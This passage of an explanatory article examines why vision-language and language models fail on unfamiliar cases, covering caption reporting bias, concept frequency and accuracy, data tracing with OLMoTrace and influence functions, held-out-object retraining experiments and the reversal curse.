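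A follow-up experiment filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "nematode" for cats and butterflies. The errors clustered around things the crosses resembled, so they show which cue the networks followed, just as "four" does for the dog. All three answers are ImageNet categories, so networks trained to choose from that list had a label available for a pattern of crosses, which a person choosing among everyday objects might not have considered.

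The results don't settle whether training is the cause. Overall, networks trained on both images and text had recognition scores closer to people's, which suggests that training matters. But dpa-AFX reports that they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the weakness of purely feed-forward CNNs comes from their architecture and that more data won't fix it. In the 2018 study, however, training on restyled images made networks rely more on shape, which counts against the strongest form of this view.

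Researchers also disagree about whether "texture bias" is the right description. A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how well it could use the other one. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one kind of information at a time, and concluded that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Newer training methods or architectures reduced this dependence. The study also found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. We would expect this if networks learn whichever cue is useful in their data, though the fields may also differ in other ways.

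A reliance on local shape would also help explain why networks fail on tasks that require combining pieces into a whole. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 models on objects with fragmented outlines, and the vast majority failed badly.

A single bias score can hide this kind of failure. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27% when the pictures had no shading to suggest depth. The reported texture bias of 44% is texture's share of those two figures combined (27/62), so it leaves out the 38% of trials in which the networks identified neither. People told to name the shape were right 87% of the time, well above the networks' combined 62% for shape and texture. The comparison is not exact, because people's instructions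 differed from the networks' task.

### Are unusual cases simply harder?

Matched pairs support the training explanation only if the unfamiliar item isn't harder for some other reason. A five-legged dog, for example, has one more leg to count, and its legs may overlap in confusing ways. The most common check is to test people, but the result depends on how long they can look. Vo and colleagues showed their animal images to 78 people for 0.2 to 2 seconds. With 2 seconds, people were right on 94% of the altered animals. With 0.2 seconds, they were right on 93% of the ordinary animals but only 50% of the altered ones, and about two-thirds of their errors gave the usual number of legs.

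People therefore show the same two signs as the models, a large drop in accuracy and errors that match the usual answer, when they have time for only a glance. The altered pictures are harder because they need a closer look. People recover almost completely when they get one, whereas extra reasoning helped the models in Alzahrani and colleagues' test only slightly. Only 16 to 28 people were tested at each viewing time, but the difference between 50% and 94% is too large to put down to chance.

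Alzahrani and colleagues report that people scored 97.5% on their altered pictures. This score is based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, while each model answered alone. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The human score shows that the pictures are readable, but it may overstate how well one person would do.

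Another check uses equally difficult items that have no usual answer. Vo and colleagues gave a small open vision-language model pictures of four or five rectangles, and pictures of animals with four or five legs. It was right on 66% of the rectangles and 50% of the animals. Guessing would score 50% on either. On the five-legged animals, it answered "four" 99% of the time. Familiarity lowered the model's accuracy, but it was also poor at telling four rectangles from five.

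On Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. This supports the objection that large counts are harder for these models. If the models had also been counting in the ordinary pictures, their accuracy there should have fallen as the count rose. It did not fall steadily, so they were probably recalling the answer.

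Experimenters can also make the subject less recognisable while leaving the parts to be counted intact. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except those parts, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by about four points. Blurring would not normally make counting easier, so the gain is evidence that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. Vo and colleagues got a larger effect by removing or changing the background. The share of answers giving the usual number fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that moved away from the usual number were still wrong. Expectation and weak counting therefore both contributed to the errors.

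The objection is stronger against the language tests. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, and would blame lack of practice rather than a blind spot. Wu and colleagues asked simpler questions about each altered rule to check that the models understood it, but understanding a rule doesn't make it as easy to apply as the familiar one. McCoy and colleagues' cipher test avoids this problem better, because the rule stays the same and only the probability of the answer changes.

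Difficulty can also distort comparisons between subjects. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, the models were right on 20% of the altered insects and other bugs but 82% of the altered housing. The models may be more strongly biased toward the usual number for bugs than for houses. But many bugs have six or more legs, and large counts are harder for the models anyway. A fairer comparison would alter a bug part that comes in small numbers, such as the two antennae, and a house part with the same usual count.

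## Counting and tracing what was in the training data

Matched pairs can't show which training data gave a model its expectations. To investigate this, researchers can count how often a concept appears in the data and compare that count with how well models handle the concept. They can also trace a single output back to the training examples that made it likely.

### What captions leave out

Reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, affects all kinds of text. People breathe far more often than they murder, but "people murder" is a more common phrase in text than "people breathe". A model that used word counts to estimate how often things happen would rate murder as more common than breathing. Kamath and colleagues looked for the same kind of bias in the captions that VLMs learn from.

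They started from the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language. He argued that people in conversation try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. Someone captioning a photo of two pets will write "a cat and a dog". Writing "a cat left of a dog" would imply that the position mattered, and the reader might not know whose left it was. "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats", and few readers care about the exact number. People also don't usually mention what is absent from a photo, such as a parrot. If a boy is throwing a ball, it's too obvious to mention that the ball will fall. Captions can therefore be expected to contain little about spatial relations, counts, negation or time, however many of them a developer collects.

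This theory predicts which information will be scarce, but earlier studies had already reported that VLMs were poor at counting and spatial reasoning, so it did not predict those failures.

### Estimating how rare something is

Kamath and colleagues searched captions for keywords, such as "left of" and "under" for spatial relations, the numbers from two to ten for counts, "not" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many matches were irrelevant. For example, "under" in "jeans under $25" refers to a price, not a position. So they checked 100 matches of each kind in each collection by hand, then multiplied the share of captions containing a keyword by the share of checked matches that described something visible in the picture.

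In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, 8.8% of captions contain a number keyword. About a fifth of the checked matches were genuine counts, which gives an estimate of 1.7%. The table compares LAION-2B with the training data of Molmo, an open VLM whose developers asked people to describe images in detail, including how many objects there were and where:

| | LAION-2B: keyword | LAION-2B: estimated true share | Molmo: keyword | Molmo: estimated true share |
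|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% | 28.8% | 16.8% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Time | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. For counting in LAION-2B, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.0% to 2.4% because of chance variation in the sample. This is precise enough to show that counts are scarce, but not to compare collections that differ only slightly. The search also misses other wordings, such as "beneath" or "a trio of". Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it nearly always appeared in phrases such as "on sale".

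These shares are small compared with the 3.2% of LAION captions that contain the word "black". Even so, 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million examples of spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues argue that some concepts need more examples than others. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so each example helps with the next, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one helps less with the other.

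### Do models fail where data are scarce?

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on the same four skills, most of them with multiple-choice questions about pictures. In the spatial questions, for example, a model had to pick which of four relations held between two household objects. Pairs of expert annotators got everything right.

| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
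| Number of questions | 412 | 507 | 800 | 200 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained only on LAION, scores worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". When asked to choose a true caption of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", it picks the one that names the car's actual colour.

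The ten models with open training data averaged 46%, or 54 points below people, but their scores varied widely. The better of the two Molmo models was 27 points below people, and the weakest of the six OpenCLIP models was 71 points below. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best closed models of that time had almost solved the spatial questions. The closed models' developers haven't published the training data, so those models' scores can't support or refute an explanation based on captions.

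Molmo has far more spatial language in its training data than OpenCLIP and does far better on spatial questions, as the training explanation predicts. But the two models also differ in design and training objective. Comparing skills within Molmo avoids that problem, and there more data does not always go with better performance. Molmo's data contain about ten times as much negation as language about time, yet it beats chance by much more on time than on negation. Some skills seem to be harder to learn from the same amount of data.

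### More captions, more languages and new instructions

If people everywhere leave the same things out of captions, collecting more captions shouldn't help much. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion images. Larger models and datasets did not improve results on spatial relations or time, and the error rate on negation stayed near 87%. Counting did improve, but the trend implies that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

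This is good evidence that scale alone would not have fixed OpenCLIP, but it also counts against the simplest data explanation, that the only problem was too few spatial captions. A collection 25 times larger should contain about 25 times as many, yet accuracy on spatial questions didn't rise. The training objective may be part of the cause, because CLIP can usually match a caption to its picture without using the words about position.

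The test of other languages is less convincing. Adding captions translated into English lowered OpenCLIP's scores on three of the four skills. Kamath and colleagues conclude from this that speakers of all languages leave out the same information. But they tested only one such model, and its counting score fell from 43% to 23%. If the translated captions also lacked counts, the score should have stayed about the same. The original model may have had an advantage because the counting pictures came from LAION and it could have seen them in training.

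Changing the instructions for caption writers had a clearer effect. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 pictures under different instructions. The instructions from COCO, an established caption collection, produced only 2 captions with a negation and 2 that referred to time. When the researchers asked for negation, time, counts and spatial relations, those numbers rose to 52 and 44. Captions with counts rose from 23 to 39, and those with spatial relations from 8 to 14. Requiring at least 50 words instead of 8 roughly doubled the share of captions with counts and spatial relations, but produced no negations or references to time in 50 captions. People can easily supply this information, but most don't unless asked.

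Collecting a large training set this way was too expensive, so the researchers used existing counting questions for the extra training described earlier. With 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, LLaVA-1.5-13B's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the control set, in which only 6.9% of examples involved counting, it rose to 50.7%. The difference is 3.7 points on 507 questions, with a standard error of about three points if we treat the scores as independent. This is weak evidence that the extra counting examples helped.

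### How accuracy rises with frequency

For ordinary objects, the link between frequency and accuracy is more regular. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. The double check matters because captions and pictures often don't match. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, and 36% of those in a collection from the photo site Flickr, the caption and the picture shared none of the listed concepts.

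The researchers compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP. Average accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its frequency increased tenfold. This is called a log-linear relation:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training examples that contain the concept, b is the gain for each tenfold increase in n, and a sets the starting level.

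Suppose b is 8 points and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples. It would need 10,000 examples to reach 48%, and 100,000 to reach 56%. Reaching 80%, a gain of 40 points, would take 40/8 = 5 tenfold increases, or 100,000 times the data. That is 100 million examples of this one concept, equal to a quarter of the pictures in LAION-400M.

The same formula implies that rare concepts need far fewer new pictures to improve than common ones. Going from 10 examples to 100 takes 90 new pictures and gains 8 points, while the same gain takes 9 million new pictures for a concept that already has 1 million. A developer can therefore do better by choosing data than by collecting more of everything. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that samples rare concepts more often. It beat an earlier method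 on rare concepts while training on half as many samples, and it lost almost nothing on common ones.

Fully balancing the data is difficult. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts they studied were very rare in every collection. According to *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), collections remain lopsided even when developers take a similar number of images for each search term, because one term can bring in many concepts.

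Near-copies of test pictures in the training data could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a collection of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to the tests had been removed. Accuracy fell, but it was still higher for concepts that appeared more often in the training data. The same was true of models trained on artificial images and captions with a different mix of common and rare concepts, which makes it less likely that the concepts rare on the web just happen to be the difficult ones.

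Later tests found similar relations for other tasks. *GuessBench* (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to guess what people had built in the game Minecraft. GPT-4o tended to be more accurate when the answer appeared more often in Dolma, an open text collection. The correlation was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied pairs of concepts. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

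PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

For example, if "dog" appeared in 1% of captions and "surfboard" in 0.1%, the two would appear together by chance in 0.001%. If they actually appeared together in 0.01%, the pair would be ten times as common as expected. The PMI formula divides by each word's frequency, so a low PMI means an unusual pairing rather than an unusual object.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures of paired concepts and had CLIP identify one concept in each picture. CLIP was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI (a measure of how often two concepts appear together relative to chance) than on the 5% with the highest. They also pasted small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs. For the same main object, accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the added object rarely appeared with it in captions. Larger models reduced the gap on the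 generated pictures only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

Extra training on the pasted pictures reduced the gap to 1 point on new pasted pictures but made little difference on the generated ones. This repair was narrow, like the game-specific harness for ARC-AGI-3.

### Why counts can mislead

The earlier objection that rare things may be harder in themselves applies to several of these results. Kamath and colleagues found that models did worse on "left" and "right" than on "on" and "under", and that captions mention left and right less often. But left and right also depend on the viewer's position, which makes them harder to learn and is one reason people avoid them. Udandarao and colleagues' list of the rarest concepts includes the tropical kingbird, which looks so much like several related species that many people would struggle to name it too.

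The strong correlations can also make predictions look more precise than they are, because they usually compare averages. Qu and Xie report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures, but accuracy differs by only 14 points between the PMI extremes, so PMI is a poor guide to whether CLIP will get a particular picture right. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* also reports that models did badly on some very common objects. Frequency therefore predicts which groups of concepts will cause trouble better than it explains an individual failure.

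A keyword count may also measure the wrong thing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared when models acquired writing concepts with how often the words in each concept's name appeared in Dolma. Models acquired "active voice" late, although both words are common, presumably because most uses of "active" and "voice" have nothing to do with grammar. Conversely, a keyword count misses text that conveys an idea without using the expected words. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, didn't ensure that the fact was absent.

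A search of captions can also miss information that appears only in the pictures. Almost no caption gives the number of legs on a dog, but the pictures overwhelmingly show four. The more likely problem is therefore that the model's data on dogs' legs were too uniform, although a search of the captions would suggest that it had none.

Finally, a model may not need examples of a combination if it has learned the parts. People rarely write "yellow banana" because the colour is obvious, and "green banana" is more common. VLMs still identify the colour correctly because they have learned "yellow" from many other objects. Similarly, finding no captions about yellow accordions would be a poor reason to expect a model to fail on one.

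Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested this on pictures of object combinations that were absent from CLIP's training data. They accurately predicted its performance from how often each object appeared separately. This seems to conflict with Qu and Xie's finding that the pairing matters, but they could both be true if CLIP can combine familiar objects but loses some accuracy when the pairing is unusual. The teams also used different tasks, so their results are hard to compare directly.

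### Tracing exact wording

Tracing starts from a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's complete training data for passages from its answer. The tool works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish their training data. For the largest OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

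Searching all of this data for every answer would take far too long, so the developers prepare an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

OLMoTrace starts at each point in the answer and finds the longest passage that also appears in the training data, then keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem using a calculation that appeared word for word in its post-training data.

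A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that the model learned them from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. Finding no match is even less informative, because the same idea may appear in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code and found that OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at identifying the source of anything longer than 15 tokens.

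Exact search works better for tracing memorised text than for explaining blind spots. If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, a search for "four" in the training data returns an enormous number of documents, and none of them explains why the model gave that answer.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions can link an output to training examples that share none of its wording. The direct way to measure an example's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every example is impossible for a large model, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

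I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the output we want to explain. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each of the model's weights, how much the loss on z would change if that weight increased slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for q. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of weight changes that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

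The formula estimates how removing z would shift the weights, and how that shift would change the loss on q. A positive score means that removing z would make q less likely, so z helped to produce it, and a negative score means the opposite.

In an invented model with two weights, ∇L(q) is (2, −1) and the gradient for one training example is (1, −1). If we ignore curvature, the example's score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so it supports the output. An example with gradient (−1, 1) scores −3 and works against the output, while one with gradient (1, 2) scores 0. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight, the first example's score drops to 2 × 1/4 + (−1) × (−1) = 1.5, because training on it would have moved that weight less.

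The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is also far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

A more basic limitation for studying blind spots is that the formula estimates the effect of removing one example at a time. If a model learns the same expectation from a million photographs of four-legged dogs, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they may be the whole cause. The method also can't score an example that was never in the data, so it can't directly identify an omission.

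### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

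They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

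The influential documents for math questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

If this is right, fixing a missing fact and fixing a missing skill require different data. A model that doesn't know when a library opened probably needs documents that give the date, while one that can't calculate slopes may need good demonstrations of the method rather than examples with every possible pair of points. Counting how often a specific problem appears in the training data would then be a poor way to predict reasoning failures.

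The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the most influential documents for mathematics might lie outside the sample. They think this is unlikely because the documents they did find were so relevant. They also ignored the influence of post-training and estimated effects on the probability of an answer rather than on whether it was correct. They checked the method on a smaller training run, where removing influential examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports using the scores as a guide but doesn't confirm the findings about pretraining.

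### Do influence functions find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions more directly in 2026. They trained small language models with and without sentences containing a particular feature, such as reflexive pronouns. If only the model trained with those sentences prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it probably learned the difference from them, so an influence function should rank them highly.

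The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the feature. For reflexive pronouns, only 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves, which is still far better than chance because a fact might appear in only a few dozen of the 5 million sentences searched.

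Some of the apparent misses were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". With facts, it's hard even to say which sentences a method should find. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only about three points, so the models must have learned most of what they knew from something else. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reached a similar conclusion by editing training documents and repeating part of the training. Neither shared keywords nor standard search methods found all the documents that mattered.

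Newer methods try to reduce the effect of superficial similarities. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) measures a document's effect on a concept inside the model instead of on one example of its output. The method performed about as well as standard influence functions and needed much less computation. But a high influence score still doesn't prove causation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed data or changed its weight.

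*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the best test of these methods is whether they help developers choose better training data. It also points out that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the ones it needs next. This is especially true of blind spots. Tracing the answer "four" might lead to thousands of pictures of ordinary dogs, when the useful addition would be pictures of unusual ones.

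### When the data are secret

None of these methods can give a firm answer about a model whose training data are secret. Outsiders can't count the training examples, search the training text or calculate the influence of documents they don't have. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because influence functions need the training examples too.

Researchers often use an open collection as a substitute for secret training data, as *GuessBench* did for GPT-4o. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) suggests the same approach for separating the effects of a word's frequency and meaning. The similarity between web collections gives this approach some support. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies in different collections. Qu and Xie also found that counts from LAION-400M helped predict the performance of a VLM built on OpenAI's version of CLIP,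 whose training data are secret.

An open collection used as a substitute for a model's training data can show that something is rare on the web, but not that it was rare in that model's training. The developer may have bought private data, generated artificial examples or added thousands of practice problems in post-training. The collection can't show, for example, whether the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had practised on similar games.

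Developers could answer many of these questions. Any company can use Liu and colleagues' search method on its own training data, and Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's private data because several of them worked there. But outsiders can't fully repeat such a study, so they have to trust the company's account of what the data contained. Even open data can become harder to check. By July 2025, some of the LAION pictures that Kamath and colleagues needed for their counting test had disappeared from the web.

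## Retraining models with data removed or added

Retraining a model on changed data is the strongest test of whether its training caused a failure. Counting and tracing can suggest that a gap in the data was the cause, but they can't confirm it because they leave the data unchanged. If an experimenter trains the same model twice, changing only the data, and the errors reliably differ, the data must have caused the difference.

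Retraining is also the most expensive method. Each question takes at least two training runs, and ideally more, because even runs on identical data differ a little by chance. Few people could afford this for a frontier model, so researchers use small models, invented facts or only the last stage of training. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on an existing model, costs less, but a small gain can be hard to interpret, as with the extra counting examples described earlier. Removing data is also difficult because the filter has to catch every example, including misspelled captions and unlabelled pictures, and it removes whatever else those examples contained.

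### Objects that each half of the model knows

In the held-out objects experiment, Gideoni and colleagues removed only the examples that connect a picture of an object with its name. The vision encoder was an image classifier that had already learned every held-out object as a category. They avoided CLIP's encoder because its training on captions would already have linked the pictures to words. After training, they also tested the language model on its own with descriptions such as "a horse-like animal with black and white stripes", and it still recognised the objects.

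For the main experiment, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion weights. They held out 15 objects, including zebras, violins and volcanoes. To avoid removing too much data from any one model, they trained three versions, each with five of the objects missing. They dropped an image–text pair if the text named a held-out object or if a CLIP model classified the picture as probably showing one. This removed at most 9% of the data. They then tested each object on about 100 new pictures.

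They also ran two smaller experiments, with five held-out objects and 210 million weights. In both, they froze the vision and language models and trained only the adapter between them. One model described pictures, and the other chose the matching text from 1,000 options.

| Held-out objects correctly identified | Pairs with the objects removed | All pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures, 210 million weights | 1.2% | 84.0% |
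| Choosing a text, 210 million weights | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Describing pictures, 7 billion weights | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The wrong descriptions suggest that the large model had received the visual details but hadn't connected them to the right word. It described a pizza as a round pie with a crust and a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". More powerful adapters didn't help the small models, which still named the objects in only about 2% of pictures.

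The large model may have done better partly because some examples slipped through the filter. The researchers first removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the 20 or so pairs they missed were enough to make the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter picture filter roughly halved its accuracy on the held-out objects. Guessing from context, such as mentioning a toothbrush in any bathroom, seems to explain little, because accuracy was still 19.6% when the researchers asked only for the main object in the picture.

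The toothbrush accident also suggests that a large model may need very few examples to close this kind of gap, at least for an object that both halves have already learned.

### Why the knowledge doesn't transfer

Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the image and text vectors. They compare the similarity structure of each set, which is a table of how similar each concept is to every other. If v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for two concepts, scaled to length 1, their similarity is the dot product v₁ · v₂, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

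If the image vectors and the text vectors had identical tables of similarities, a linear map could turn every image vector into the matching text vector while preserving those similarities. An adapter that learned this map from some concepts could also work for others. Similarly, a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors can translate words that it wasn't trained on.

The actual tables differ considerably. In one example from COCO, two photographs of city streets have an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of only 0.44. Two bird pictures have almost identical captions, with a similarity of 0.97, but an image similarity of −0.06. Across COCO, the typical difference between image and text similarities was 3.3 times the difference between two text models. The difference between two image models was only 1.3 times the difference between two text models.

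Different tables rule out a map that preserves similarities, but a more flexible linear map might still exist. Such a map requires any linear relation between the image vectors to hold between the text vectors too. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in one set, it must in the other. The researchers tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model ranked the right answer among its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every image model did so less than 45% of the time. The test favours text, since many of the analogies involve countries or abstract words that are hard to photograph.

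The researchers conclude that larger models won't remove the mismatch, because pictures and captions contain different information. VLMs can still connect the two, as the large model named most of the objects when its training included the relevant picture-caption pairs. The mismatch is more useful for explaining why a model that has learned to name horses and giraffes can't automatically name zebras. That failure is still simple to repair by adding pairs that show zebras.

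The earlier comparison of 37 vision encoders also tests whether the same mismatch could explain other failures. The researchers measured alignment by checking how often items that were close neighbours among the image vectors were also close among the text vectors. Alignment correlated with scores on tests of altered animals and logos, simple geometry and two other known failures. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of visual reasoning, which suggests that the better-aligned encoders weren't just better at everything.

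However, 26 of the 37 encoders were versions that other people had fine-tuned, for example to detect watermarks or classify chest X-rays. Such narrow training might lower both alignment and test scores without one causing the other. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is circumstantial and that they haven't shown that repairing the alignment reduces the failures. To show this, someone would have to improve one encoder's alignment without changing its other abilities, then check whether the resulting VLM made fewer mistakes on pictures such as the five-legged dog.

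### The reversal curse

In retraining experiments on text, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". They invented facts about fictional people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a work called "A Journey Through Time", so that the models couldn't have seen them before.

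The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first, each worded in 30 ways. For the description-first facts, the largest version supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For the name-first facts, it was right 50% of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse.

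A model might learn something about the reversed fact without learning enough to answer correctly. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues prompted the model with a description and found that it gave the matching name no higher a probability than a random name. The result was the same for versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Yet models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

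GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Most texts that mention both probably name the celebrity first, but the researchers couldn't check this because OpenAI hadn't published the training data.

### What reversed text supplies

The invented-facts experiment also included some facts in both orders, to teach the model that such facts are reversible. This didn't help the model reverse facts that appeared in only one order. The training data seemed to have to include each particular fact in reverse.

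*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested reverse training as a way to supply the missing data. The researchers used each training text twice, once in its normal order and once reversed, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation, and better on standard tests than standard models trained on the same amount of original text.

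Adding reversed text works, but the failure also depends on the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a left-to-right model predicts each token only from those before it. Training on "A is B" therefore raises the probability of B after A but doesn't directly train the model to predict A from B. An objective that hides A and trains the model to fill it in can do this without any new facts.

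According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Changing Llama's fine-tuning objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, identified which part of such training matters. They taught models most facts in both orders but held back the reverse of some facts for testing. Models trained with ordinary next-word prediction scored close to zero on the held-back reversals. The researchers then tried a fill-in-the-blank model that could use the words on both sides of a gap, and a left-to-right model that saw each fact with a word hidden, followed by the complete fact.

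| Accuracy on reversed facts | Fill-in-the-blank model | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either model, if A was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative because it shows that models able to read in both directions still needed practice at predicting A. The difference between the other two columns is harder to interpret because the researchers used different pretrained models, of very different sizes, for the nonsense words and the celebrities.

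The distinction between a data problem and an objective problem is therefore partly artificial. The models had not been trained to predict A from B, and either reversed text or a new objective can provide that training. Listing which facts are in the training data is not enough to predict blind spots, because a fact can appear thousands of times, always in the wrong order for the question.

### Newer results on reversal

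Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether models fail on reversed questions because they don't understand that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A was the father of B, the best models could say who the son of A was more than 95% of the time, although the text had never stated it. A comes before B in the question and its answer, as it did in the original sentence. Accuracy fell sharply when that order was reversed. Training on both orders reduced the problem, and models that don't generate text from left to right didn't show it.

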